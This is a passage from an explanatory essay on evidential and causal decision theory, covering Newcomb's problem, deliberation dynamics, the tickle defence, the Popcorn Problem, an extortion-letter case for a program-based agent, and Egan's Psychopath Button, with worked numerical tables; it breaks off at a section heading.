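Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.2p(1 − p). The gap is then 0.8 when the agent is evenly divided (p = 1/2), as in Huttegger's original numbers, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

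| p (probability of taking both) | Gap | Value of both boxes minus value of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −$799,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | −$287,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0317 | −$30,680 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | −$2,197 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | about 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | +$680 |

An agent that starts with p at 0.5 sees a large advantage in taking one box, so p falls. As it falls, the gap narrows and the advantage shrinks, until the two acts tie when p is about 0.0003. If p moves slightly away from this value, it returns, because taking both boxes looks better below it and taking one box looks better above it. The agent is left with about one chance in 3,200 of taking both boxes and is, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts."

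The gap is symmetrical, so there is another tie near 0.9997, but this one is unstable. Just below it, taking one box looks better and p falls to 0.0003, while just above it, taking both looks better and p rises to 1, where it stays. An agent in this model therefore takes both boxes only if it was already more than 99.97 per cent sure that it would.

Where the agent gets stuck, EDT ranks the two acts equally and so permits either, but CDT still forbids taking one box. If a causal decision theorist deliberated by the same law, using CDT's values, taking both boxes would look a thousand dollars better at every stage, and p would rise to 1 unless the agent started out certain of what it would do.

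The exact formula for the gap doesn't matter much. Any gap that is large in the middle and shrinks continuously to zero at both ends has to pass through 0.001, and deliberation that starts in the middle will stop there. Changing the prizes has a larger effect. If the transparent box held $100,000, the tie would come at a gap of 0.1, and the agent would stop at a p of about 0.03. If it held more than $800,000, the gap would never be large enough for one box to look better, and every agent would end up taking both.

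Skyrms's result depends on the assumption that p determines the gap. In his model, the agent can learn more about itself only by becoming more certain of what it will do, and once the two acts seem equally good, it has no reason to become more certain of either.

### Eells's reply: the urgency of deciding

Eells replied in 1984 with a new model that kept the assumption that the gap vanishes as the agent becomes certain, but dropped Skyrms's law of motion. In this model an agent can feel some urgency to decide, and late in deliberation it avoids states in which it would remain undecided. Eells argued that such an agent doesn't stay at the tie and goes on to take both boxes.

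Huttegger objects that by adding urgency, Eells has changed the theory he was defending. The addition is natural, since people who find two options equally good don't usually deliberate forever. But EDT evaluates acts by the agent's probabilities and by how desirable it finds the outcomes, and neither determines whether the agent is hasty or a procrastinator. If the recommendation depends on the agent's impatience, it comes from a new theory that includes parts of EDT. The original aim was to show that EDT, more or less as it stood, already agreed with CDT.

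He also doubts that urgency would lead the agent to take both boxes, and the numbers above give this doubt real weight. At the tie, the agent is already 99.97 per cent sure that it will take one box. If it only wants to stop being undecided, the shortest way is to become completely sure of that. It could object that, once it was sure, taking both boxes would look a thousand dollars better. But following that thought only returns it to the tie, unless something pushes its confidence below 99.97 per cent, and impatience alone gives it no reason to go that far.

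### Huttegger's model: the gap closes by itself

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's law of motion and changes the other assumption. He thinks Skyrms was wrong to equate the end of deliberation with certainty about what one will do. An agent might know everything relevant about its own attitudes and still be undecided. Conversely, the agent stuck at 0.0003 still has a gap of 0.001, so it has more to learn about how its attitudes bear on the prediction. It seems to have no reason to stop thinking just because the two acts currently look equally good.

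In Huttegger's 2023 model, the two conditional probabilities therefore change by a separate process, which he calls the independence dynamics. Whenever P(M | one box) is higher than P(M | both boxes), the first falls and the second rises, whatever the value of p. Once they are equal, they stay equal. He intends this to represent an agent that gradually learns about its own inclinations and so has less to learn from its act.

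Suppose, again only for illustration, that the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with every round of deliberation.

| Round | Gap | Value of both boxes minus value of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −$799,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −$99,000 |
| 6 | 0.0125 | −$11,500 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | −$563 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | +$219 |
| 13 | 0.0001 | +$902 |

At first the agent becomes more and more inclined to take one box, as it would in Skyrms's model. The acts tie between the ninth and tenth rounds, but the gap continues to shrink, so from the tenth round on taking both boxes looks better and p rises towards 1. The agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

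Huttegger argues that this would happen even if the agent paused when the acts tied. The pause would be unstable, because the slightest further narrowing of the gap would make taking both boxes look better and restart deliberation.

The result also doesn't depend on how fast or by what route the two probabilities meet. Khan explains that taking both boxes is better by a thousand dollars whether or not the million is there, so once the agent's act is no longer evidence about the million, EDT favours both boxes at every probability of the million. The agent takes both boxes whether the probabilities meet at 0.9, where it expects to get the million as well, or at zero, where it expects only a thousand dollars. Khan finds that the route does matter in problems where neither act is better in every state, such as Death in Damascus.

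Deliberation can take many rounds. Suppose an agent starts evenly divided and, in every round, changes its log odds of taking both boxes in proportion to the current difference in value, which satisfies Skyrms's law. In the first ten rounds, the differences in favour of one box add up to nearly $1.6 million. Each later round adds at most $1,000 in favour of two, so the agent needs about 1,600 rounds just to become evenly divided again. If it has to choose before then, it will probably take one box.

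Other rules would lead the agent to favor two boxes sooner, and Huttegger is describing an ideal agent that loses nothing by deliberating longer. Still, his model fits oddly with Eells's. Eells wanted the agent to feel some pressure to decide, and in Huttegger's model that pressure could make it choose while it still favors one box.

### When independence is not enough

Everything so far has relied on the fact that taking both boxes is better in either state. Sobel pointed out in 1986 that EDT and CDT can disagree even when this isn't so. He was willing to grant Eells that deliberation eventually makes the agent's acts independent of the states, but he argued that EDT could still recommend the wrong act.

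His example is the Popcorn Problem. A man in a cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided not to go to the lobby. He is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice, whenever there is popcorn to sell. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will go if and only if the signal influences him. His going would therefore be excellent evidence that there was popcorn.

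Sobel gives no exact figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none. Staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn, since the agent would miss it, and 0 if there is none. His probability of popcorn is 0.95 if he goes and 0.01 if he stays, and he thinks he has only a 2 per cent chance of going. His overall probability of popcorn is therefore about 0.03.

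CDT uses the 0.03, so it values going at about −9.4 and staying at about −0.1, and recommends staying. EDT values going at 9 and staying at −0.05, so it recommends going. As he deliberates, going looks better, so he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Suppose the two conditional probabilities then converge at 0.95. His acts no longer give him evidence about the popcorn, as Eells wanted, but going is now worth 9 and staying −4.75, so he goes to the lobby even though there is almost certainly nothing to buy there.

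If the probabilities meet at x, going is worth 20x − 10 and staying is worth −5x, so going is better when x is above 0.4. Newcomb's problem has no such threshold, because taking both boxes is better at every x.

Ratifiability doesn't help the man either. If he has decided to go and something stops him, such as being hit by a truck, that isn't evidence about popcorn, so going still looks best and is ratifiable. If he has decided to stay and finds himself going anyway, the natural explanation is the signal. So given that he has decided to stay, going is worth 9 and staying is worth −0.05, and staying is not ratifiable.

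In 1989 Eells replied in *The Popcorn Problem* that the case is not a genuine counterexample. The case is certainly suspicious, because the man thinks that only the signal could make him go, yet a calculation actually sends him to the lobby. If he knows this about himself, he should stop treating his going as a sign of the signal. His probability of popcorn should then stay near 0.03, and at that probability EDT also recommends staying in his seat.

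Sobel has another version in which this answer fails, because the manager is a reliable predictor who orders popcorn only when he expects to sell it and could have predicted the calculation too. But in this version it is less obvious that staying is the only sensible choice. A man who has become sure that he will go to the lobby also has reason to think that the manager foresaw it. If he updates his beliefs accordingly, CDT also recommends going.

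Sobel continued the argument in *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), where he allows that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles may never disagree in problems like Newcomb's, but holds that they would still disagree in some problems where neither act is better in every state.

### What can an agent find out by thinking?

If the man's probabilities in the popcorn case should settle at 0.03 instead of 0.95, it is because he learned that a calculation was moving him. Huttegger's model, the independence dynamics, doesn't specify what the agent learns. It assumes that the agent learns enough to close the gap. In Newcomb's problem this assumption almost entirely determines the result, since any process that closes the gap leads the agent to take both boxes.

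Whether this assumption is fair seems to depend on what the predictor based his prediction on. Suppose he looked only at the agent's first inclination, which was to take one box. The agent can notice this inclination, infer that the million is probably there, and take both boxes without becoming any less confident of the million. In this case the metatickle works perfectly, and the agent probably leaves with $1,001,000.

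Suppose instead that the predictor foresaw the agent's whole deliberation, including the turn after the ninth round. Then the agent's first inclination is weak evidence of his prediction, while the end point of its deliberation is strong evidence. The agent could know every belief and desire it has had so far and still face a large gap, because it doesn't yet know how it will finish. The gap would narrow only as the agent became more certain of its final choice, which is the assumption under which Skyrms's agent got stuck.

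Huttegger allows that the gap may not close. Deliberation can repeat itself without producing new information, and an agent may believe that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see itself as acting with integrity, because it thinks something besides its beliefs, its desires and the rule it accepts is influencing its choice.

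## Hidden causes of choice: when others know the agent better than it knows itself

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from brain scans. He has noticed that people with a shallow fold in one part of the brain take one box slightly more often than people with a deep fold, so he puts the million in the opaque box for anyone whose fold is shallow. Nobody can feel how deep the fold is, so an agent can list all its beliefs and desires and follow its deliberation to the end and still not know what the scan showed.

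The fold can change what EDT recommends even if it influences choice very little. Suppose that, among people who know exactly what the agent knows about itself, half have the shallow fold. They take one box with probability 0.5 + d if the fold is shallow and 0.5 − d if it is deep. The probability of the million is then 0.5 + d for an agent that takes one box and 0.5 − d for an agent that takes both. With the usual prizes, EDT takes one box once d exceeds 0.0005, which means the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Among 10,000 people with the shallow fold, 5,006 taking one box instead of 5,000 is enough.

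Nobody could notice an influence of this size by introspection. Even an outside observer would need about four million recorded choices for an accuracy of 50.05 per cent to be two standard errors above chance.

The agent doesn't have to believe in the fold either. Suppose it thinks the predictor is almost certainly guessing, but gives a small probability c to his having a scan that is right 60 per cent of the time. The probability of the million is then 0.2c higher given that the agent takes one box than given that it takes both, so under EDT it takes one box if c is more than one in two hundred. This threshold is low partly because the million is so much larger than the $1,000 in the transparent box. If the transparent box held $100,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55 per cent of the time for the agent to take one box.

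### Where the hidden cause gets in

Armendt's statement of the tickle defence helps show what has gone wrong. It assumes that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent is fully aware, or aware enough, of all of these. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* adds a premise about cases where the agent fails to do what it has chosen. Given any state of the world, the agent must be exactly as likely to choose A and do B by mistake as to choose B and do A by mistake.

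Which premise fails depends on how the fold works. If it works through judgement, as one version of the lesion did, choices don't depend only on the factors named in the defence. If it makes people want the million a little more than they realise, the premise about awareness fails. And if it affects the hand after the agent has chosen, the slips are not symmetric.

Asymmetric slips can be rare and still matter. Suppose people choose one box half the time, whatever their fold. Of those with the shallow fold who choose both boxes, one in a hundred reaches for only one by mistake, and nobody slips in the other direction. The probability of the million is then about 0.5025 for people who take one box and 0.4975 for people who take both. The gap is 0.005, so EDT favours taking one box by about $4,000. (As with the lesion that moved Susan's hand, applying EDT to the decision instead of the movement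 solves this problem.)

Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended the premise about slips in 1986. They argued that an agent shouldn't think standards of rational choice apply to its problem if it believes that its act will match the state of the world however it deliberates. They also suggested that the standards apply less as the slips become more lopsided, so EDT goes wrong only to the extent that nobody should be using it. Armendt doubts that the standards weaken gradually in this way. He says that even if they do, EDT still fails in problems where they apply to a considerable degree. The figures above support his view, since an agent that does what it chose at least 99 times in 100 is surely making a choice.

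### Lewis's objection and the appeal to integrity

In a 1981 passage that Huttegger quotes, David Lewis granted that the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover what it is rational for a "partly rational agent" to do. Such an agent doesn't know its own beliefs and desires, or doesn't choose on the basis of them, so it violates one of Armendt's first two premises and may face a Newcomb problem.

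Huttegger replies that we should compare decision theories in their best versions, since every theory of rational choice demands more than real people can manage. To follow CDT, for example, an agent has to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship, which may also be too hard for it. To judge which theory is the better guide, we should ask what each recommends to an agent that can use it properly, regardless of how often people can.

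This is a reasonable answer if the agent is merely bad at using EDT, since a theory isn't to blame for its user's mistakes in calculation. But the agent with the fold may calculate perfectly and have accurate beliefs about everything it has evidence for, including the predictor's record. It lacks a fact about its own brain, and more skill in applying EDT wouldn't supply that fact. Even an ideal calculator applying the best version of EDT to this evidence would take one box.

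Paul Horwich gave Lewis a different answer. Huw Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) reports that Horwich thought we equivocate when we evaluate actions. We may call an act irrational because it rests on irrational beliefs, even if it was the correct act given those beliefs. Price argues similarly that a smoker who treats her own choice as evidence of a gene is making a mistaken inference, and that EDT isn't to blame for how she then acts on it. But this defence requires the inference to be mistaken, and Huttegger himself sees nothing obviously irrational in believing that a predictor knows more about one's choices than one does.

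Huttegger also replies to the problem by appealing to integrity. An agent that thinks a fold is nudging it doesn't see itself as acting purely on its beliefs, its desires and the rule it accepts. Huttegger describes it as "of two minds" because it deliberates with one part of itself while observing another part. He concludes that EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

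This reply seems too close to agreeing with Lewis to answer him. Lewis asked what a partly rational agent should do, and whether its theory would guide it correctly. The reply explains why such an agent is in an awkward position, but EDT still recommends that it take one box, which was Lewis's complaint. Huttegger acknowledges this and calls his reconciliation of the two theories modest.

He does think the exceptions are special, which is harder to accept. By the figures above, an agent loses its protection if it gives a probability above one in two hundred to a scan that is right 60 per cent of the time. Few people could honestly put the probability that low, so if integrity requires them to, hardly anyone should expect to meet that ideal.

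Huttegger adds that a causal decision theorist with a hidden fold is no better off as an agent, and may take both boxes "for the wrong reasons". Sobel made the same complaint about EDT, but it has less force against causal decision theory. Both boxes together hold a thousand dollars more than the opaque box alone, which is a good reason to take both even if a fold helped cause the choice.

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn suggests that the common cause of the prediction and the act in Newcomb's problem may be the agent's own decision. Someone may have been committed to taking one box all along, without having thought about it, and discover this by deliberating. The commitment then causes both the prediction and the act. Spohn, who had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, argues that even a causal decision theorist should take one box.

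Spohn compares two stories about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by a route other than smoking, a rational person shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke. The fold is like the gene, so his argument gives the agent with the fold no reason to take one box. He admits that it sounds strange to be decided without having reflected. An agent that finds no such commitment in itself when it meets the boxes is also too late to acquire one that the predictor could have seen.

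### Ramsey's thesis

All these replies accept that an agent's act can give it evidence about the past. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, denied this. He wrote that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event" (quoted by Huttegger). In his view, other people can treat what I do now as a sign of the past, and so can I later, but while I am choosing, my choice affects only the probability of the future.

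If Ramsey was right, the agent needs no self-knowledge. On his view, the probability of the million is the same given either act because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so an EDT agent takes both boxes however well the predictor knows it.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, is among the thesis's critics. One difficulty is that the thesis lets an agent's beliefs change in a way the agent can foresee. The agent may know before choosing that it will give the million a probability of 0.9 just after taking one box, or 0.1 just after taking both. Ordinarily, if I know what probability I would reasonably give a claim after learning something, that is also my present probability for the claim given what I would learn. A defender of Ramsey has to explain why one's own acts are an exception.

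Price's explanation draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett. If an agent could find out, before deciding, about some state that supposedly goes with one of its acts, it could do the other act and break the correlation. Price concludes that a deliberating agent can't take its act to be correlated with anything it might, even in principle, know beforehand. For example, an agent that learned from its scan report that its fold was shallow could take both boxes.

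Price also proposes a test for which correlations an agent may ignore. If a random device decided who takes one box and who takes both, the scans would be right only half the time, so the agent should ignore the correlation with its fold and take both boxes. The same reasoning applies to smoking, since people who smoke because of a coin toss are no more likely to have the gene. But if the predictor is a seer who foresees even the coin toss, the correlation remains, and Price thinks the agent should take one box. He would also say that the million causally depends on the act, because he thinks that for one thing to cause another just is for it to remain evidence of the other when a rational agent deliberates. EDT and CDT then always agree, although many causal decision theorists would say that he has merely changed the meaning of "cause".

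The test's verdicts are appealing, but it is less clear that the agent is entitled to use it. Suppose a thousand agents leave their scan reports sealed, and the predictions turn out right for 900 of them. Some of these agents might have acted against the predictions if they had read their reports, but they didn't, so the 900 predictions are still correct. An agent that hasn't opened its own report has to decide whether its choice is more like theirs or more like a coin toss. Feeling free doesn't settle this, because the 900 presumably felt free too.

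Price mentions a bolder option, that agents regard their acts as uncaused and that doing so is part of acting freely. According to him, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock suggested that we might treat this idea as a kind of fiction. The fiction may be useful for explaining how people deliberate, but it is an uncomfortable basis for telling someone how likely they are to get a million dollars.

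### Can an agent predict itself while it deliberates?

The debate over Ramsey's thesis overlaps with another about whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi held that it can't, at least while it is deciding. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who opposes the view, summed it up in the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent that is still making up its mind can't also predict its choice, though an observer can.

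A common argument for the view uses bets. Suppose somebody offers the woman who wants to leave work early a ticket that pays $1,000 if she stays until five. She might gladly pay $900 for it and then stay. Her price would reflect how little the free afternoon is worth to her compared with the prize, not how likely she had thought she was to stay. If probabilities are whatever a person's betting odds reveal, she doesn't seem to have a probability for staying.

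But offering her the ticket changes the situation it was supposed to measure. Before the offer, she may have been nearly sure that she would leave, and may have promised a friend a lift at four. Bets are a poor way to measure how sure she was, but that doesn't show there was nothing to measure. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Alan Hájek, 2016) takes the opposite side to Spohn and Levi.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, explains how such predictions can be legitimate while the agent remains free to choose. As Price reports, Joyce holds that an agent's beliefs about its own free acts are self-supporting, because having them is evidence that they are true. If I become confident that I will take both boxes, my confidence is evidence that I will. Joyce was answering Jeffrey, who had objected that agents in Newcomb's problem know too much about their own acts to be choosing freely.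 Price also accepts that agents have special authority about their own acts, but concludes from it that a deliberating agent has no real belief about what it will do.

If Spohn and Levi are right that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own acts, then models of deliberation in which it becomes steadily more confident of taking one box or two make no sense. But the agent with the fold might still think that the million is probably there if it takes one box and probably isn't if it takes both, without saying how likely it is to do either. It could then use those conditional probabilities in EDT's formula. Spohn and Levi's view therefore rules out one way of arriving at taking both boxes, but the case for taking one remains.

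An agent can also choose badly because it is too sure of what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100. If it is certain that it will take the $1, EDT can't evaluate taking the $100, so it takes the $1. Allowing for accidents doesn't always help. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and that it will then need a $1,000 medical check-up. If it believes that it almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign of a cosmic ray and would leave it $900 worse off. So it takes the $1, and its belief remains true.

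### The letter that extracts money

One way to avoid this trouble is to stop the agent from predicting itself. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes such an agent, a computer program that chooses by proving theorems about what would follow from its acts. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a rival to both EDT and CDT. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether a search for a proof will ever succeed.) In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the program can prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both.

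But the program might also prove that it won't take one box. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the program could then prove that if it takes one box it gets $42, or any other sum. To prevent this, the program checks, before comparing payoffs, whether it can prove that it won't do some act. If it can, it does that act immediately. With only two acts, this means doing the opposite of whatever it can prove it will do. People who study such agents call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the program's proof system proves only truths, the program can never find such a proof, because it would then do the act and make the theorem false. The program therefore can't rule out any act before comparing payoffs, and it takes one box.

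The rule blocks predictions of the agent's action, but not of every event that accompanies it. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. Someone with scans of its brain might prove that it will picture a five without first proving that it will choose five. An agent whose search for proofs is limited might prove the same thing about itself without ever triggering the rule.

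The same rule could help an EDT agent by keeping it unsure what it will do, but it also exposes the agent to a form of extortion. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an artificial agent that plays the stock market and gives a probability of 0.4 per cent to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher famous for his honesty has read the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay him if he asked. He finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a letter asking for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. In the letter he explains all this, but not which of the two is the case.

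An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. A CDT agent refuses, because paying loses it an extra $100 million whether or not there is a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
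|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Letter comes; loses $100m | No letter; loses $150m | $100.2m |
| Agent that would refuse | No letter; loses nothing | Letter comes; loses $150m | $0.6m |

The two agents face the same risk of a scandal, but one of them almost always loses $100 million as well. If an EDT agent heard about the scheme in advance and expected that it would pay, it would spend up to $99.6 million to have the researcher's letters blocked.

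With these figures, an EDT agent pays only if the researcher is right at least about 99.8 per cent of the time. Scandals are so rare that if he were right only 99 per cent of the time, most of the letters that reached refusers would be his mistakes. The probability of a scandal given the letter and a refusal would be about 0.28, refusing would cost about $43 million in expectation, and the agent would refuse. The required accuracy is much lower in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the letter asks for $1,000 and the possible bad news is a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. If the chance of termites is one in a hundred (an invented figure), an EDT agent pays once the predictor is right about 51.3 per cent of the time.

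The agent might be able to protect itself by predicting its own decision. Suppose the researcher can foresee how the agent's calculation will end but not accidents afterwards, such as a cosmic ray. If the agent works out that its calculation ends in paying, it can infer that the researcher predicted payment and, given the letter, that there is no scandal. There would still be no scandal if it refused by accident, so refusing now looks better. If it works out that its calculation ends in refusing, it can infer from the letter that there is a scandal, and paying would only add to the loss.

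| What the researcher predicted | Loss if the agent pays | Loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, so there is no scandal | $100m | nothing |
| Refusal, so there is a scandal | $250m | $150m |

Refusing is better by $100 million in both rows, so refusing is the only conclusion the agent can reach and still endorse. Its knowledge of its own calculation screens off the prediction from the act, as the tickle defence requires. An agent that plays chicken lacks this knowledge. It can't prove that it will pay, because if it could, it would refuse. Its only evidence is that the researcher is right, so it pays.

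Self-prediction might not help. An agent that expected to pay and then found itself refusing might conclude that it had misjudged itself, and that the researcher, who knows it better, had foreseen the refusal. Suppose after reading the letter the agent gives probability e to having misjudged how its calculation will end, and probability a to an accident. With these payoffs, EDT refuses only if e is less than about twice a. If accidents happen once in ten thousand decisions, the agent has to be at least 99.98 per cent sure of its own calculation. But it can't be completely sure of its act, because then EDT couldn't evaluate refusing.

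The explanation of why the agent playing chicken pays has also been questioned. It assumes that the agent can't tell whether it will trigger its own rule, yet if its proof system is sound, it never will. The likely answer is that the agent can't prove this, since a consistent proof system of the usual kind can't prove its own consistency, so it has to take seriously the possibility of triggering the rule, which an outsider could dismiss.

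Yudkowsky and Soares reject the defence altogether. Their letter describes what the agent will actually do, so no accident can make the act differ from the prediction, and refusing always means termites. They say an EDT agent pays even if it has perfect self-knowledge and knows that it is going to pay. It refuses only if it gives paying a probability of zero, and they object that somebody else would then have had to work out that refusing was right and persuade the agent that it was certain to refuse.

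## The Psychopath Button and Death in Damascus: when leaning toward an act counts against it

In Newcomb's problem and the case of the letter, one act is better whatever the prediction, so an agent following CDT can ignore what its choice reveals about itself. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which the agent can't ignore this evidence, because its type determines which act is better.

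In one of them, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live alongside them than die. He believes he is probably not a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, because pressing would then kill him too. Refraining is worth 0 either way. The probability that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.05 if he refrains.

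If Paul starts out almost sure that he will refrain, his overall probability of being a psychopath is about 0.05. CDT then values pressing at

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

and tells him to press. EDT uses his probability of being a psychopath given that he presses, so it values pressing at

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85

and tells him to refrain.

Egan judged that "it's irrational for Paul to press," and *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls in which philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly agreed. David Lewis had accused evidential decision theorists of behaving like ostriches for avoiding bad news without preventing the bad outcome. *Egan and Agents* argues that Paul would instead be the ostrich if he ignored the news that pressing will probably kill him.

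Egan's Murder Lesion is closer to the smoking case. An assassin deciding whether to shoot knows that shooting would be evidence that he has a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Susan's lesion raised her risk of cancer whether or not she smoked, but the assassin's lesion spoils his plan only if he shoots. Shooting is therefore evidence about what shooting would achieve.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Ahmed prefers EDT, so he isn't arguing this to protect CDT. It seems fair to ask why Paul's act should count as evidence about his type if choosing one box is not supposed to matter as evidence about the million. But a causal decision theorist can accept both acts as evidence. That evidence can't change CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem, but it can in Paul's case, because pressing is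 better only while his probability of being a psychopath is below 0.1.

### Joyce's reply: calculate again

James Joyce replies that Paul stopped deliberating too early. When Paul works out that pressing is worth 5, he gains some reason to expect that he will press, because he tends to do what looks best. That gives him some reason to think he is a psychopath. He already has this evidence, so he should use it before he acts. As Khan describes Joyce's procedure, the agent revises its probabilities in light of each calculation until another calculation would change nothing.

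Let p be Paul's probability that he will press. His overall probability of being a psychopath is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

and CDT values pressing at 10 − 100 × (0.05 + 0.9p), which is 5 − 90p.

| Probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | CDT's value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | +5 |
| 0.02 | 0.068 | +3.2 |
| 1/18 (about 0.056) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | −13 |
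| 0.5 | 0.5 | −40 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −85 |

CDT recommends pressing only if Paul is more than 94 per cent sure that he won't. The more inclined he becomes towards either act, the better the other looks. If his confidence moves gradually towards whichever act looks better, as in Skyrms's model, it settles at a 1 in 18 chance that he will press.

The two acts are then equally good, and CDT permits either. So Joyce answers the charge that CDT requires Paul to press, but his reply doesn't imply, as Egan holds, that pressing is irrational. If Paul does press, his probability of being a psychopath rises to 0.95 and he will wish he hadn't.

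Frank Arntzenius gives a similar account of such deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Joyce both accept that the agent may regret the act it ends up with. Arntzenius thinks the regret counts against the act's rationality, and Joyce thinks it doesn't. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should end in an act rather than a probability such as one in 18.

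Suppose 18,000 people reach this point, each in a separate world with a separate button. If the probabilities are accurate, 1,000 of them press, and 950 of those are psychopaths who die. Those who press get −85 on average, so the average for the whole group is about −4.7, compared with 0 if everyone had refrained.

A causal decision theorist can answer that one person in ten in the group is a psychopath, so if everybody had pressed, the average would also have been 0. The group loses out because the psychopaths press much more often than the others. This is correct, but it doesn't make pressing attractive to Paul unless he knows what would break the tie for him. If his type would break it, pressing still means he will probably die. If he let a random device decide, pressing would give him no further evidence about his type, so his probability of being a psychopath would stay at 0.1 and pressing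 would be no worse than refraining.

### Rules that tell Paul to refrain

Neither of Paul's acts is ratifiable under CDT. If he assumes that he is going to press, refraining looks better by 85. If he assumes that he is going to refrain, pressing looks better by 5. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed, in papers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that ratifiability comes in degrees. For two acts A and B, the degree for A is

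U(A given A) − U(B given A)

and the agent should choose the act with the higher degree. Pressing scores −85 and refraining −5, so Paul should refrain. The rule also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that act scores +$1,000 and taking one box scores −$1,000.

Both results are appealing, but Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an act the agent is going to perform, even though that act has the best prospects given the information that performing it provides. In a 2024 paper, Rhys Borchert and Spencer argue that solutions to unstable cases are generally hard to combine with taking both boxes.

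*Egan and Agents* repairs EDT instead. It starts with a test for whether EDT would mislead the agent. The test assumes first that the agent has a hidden feature that the act can't influence, then that the agent lacks it, and checks whether EDT compares the acts correctly each time. The chocolate lover with migraines either is or isn't in the state that precedes a migraine, and eating the chocolate doesn't change that. EDT treats the migraine as less likely if he abstains, but he knows that it is equally likely either way. So EDT misleads him on both assumptions.

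If Paul is a psychopath, EDT is right to treat pressing the button as deadly and refraining as safe. It exaggerates the danger of pressing only if he isn't one.

Where EDT fails the test, *Egan and Agents* proposes that the agent should decide with "fictive" probabilities, which give the hidden feature the same probability whichever act the agent performs. By default, this is the average of the original probabilities. Suppose the chocolate lover's probability of being in the pre-migraine state is 0.9 if he eats and 0.2 if he abstains, so the average is 0.55. If a migraine is worth −100 and the chocolate is worth 1, ordinary EDT values eating at −89 and abstaining at −20. The modified rule values eating at −54 and abstaining at −55, so he eats.

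With the numbers used for Paul here, the average of 0.95 and 0.05 is 0.5, which makes pressing worth −40, so he refrains, as he would under ordinary EDT. The modification makes a difference if Paul also hates the idea of being a psychopath, apart from the danger. Under ordinary EDT, he would then have a second reason to refrain, because refraining lowers the probability that he is one. The modified rule removes this reason but keeps the one based on the danger.

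But averaging can go wrong. Suppose Paul's probability of being a psychopath were 0.15 if he pressed and 0.001 if he refrained. The average is about 0.076, so pressing has a value of about +2.5 under the modified rule, which recommends it. But once Paul had decided to press, his probability of being a psychopath would be 0.15, and the value of pressing would be −5. *Egan and Agents* allows an agent worried about disaster to give the higher probability more weight, or even to use it for both acts, and this would stop Paul from pressing. The verdict then depends on weights that the proposal deliberately doesn't fix.

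The paper also uses Paul against one of Huw Price's defences of EDT. Price argued that somebody who gives up chocolate only to avoid bad news is unlike the people who never wanted any, so the statistics about abstainers don't apply to him. Such a person can't say how likely a migraine is if he abstains for that reason, so he should ignore the correlation and eat. By the same reasoning, Paul can't say how likely he is to be a psychopath if he refrains only to avoid finding out. If he therefore ignored the whole correlation, he would press.

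*Egan and Agents* answers that Paul doesn't need the missing probability. The button can kill him only if he presses it, so refraining is safe whatever his type or motive. He can compare that safe outcome with −85.

### If Paul can feel his own malice

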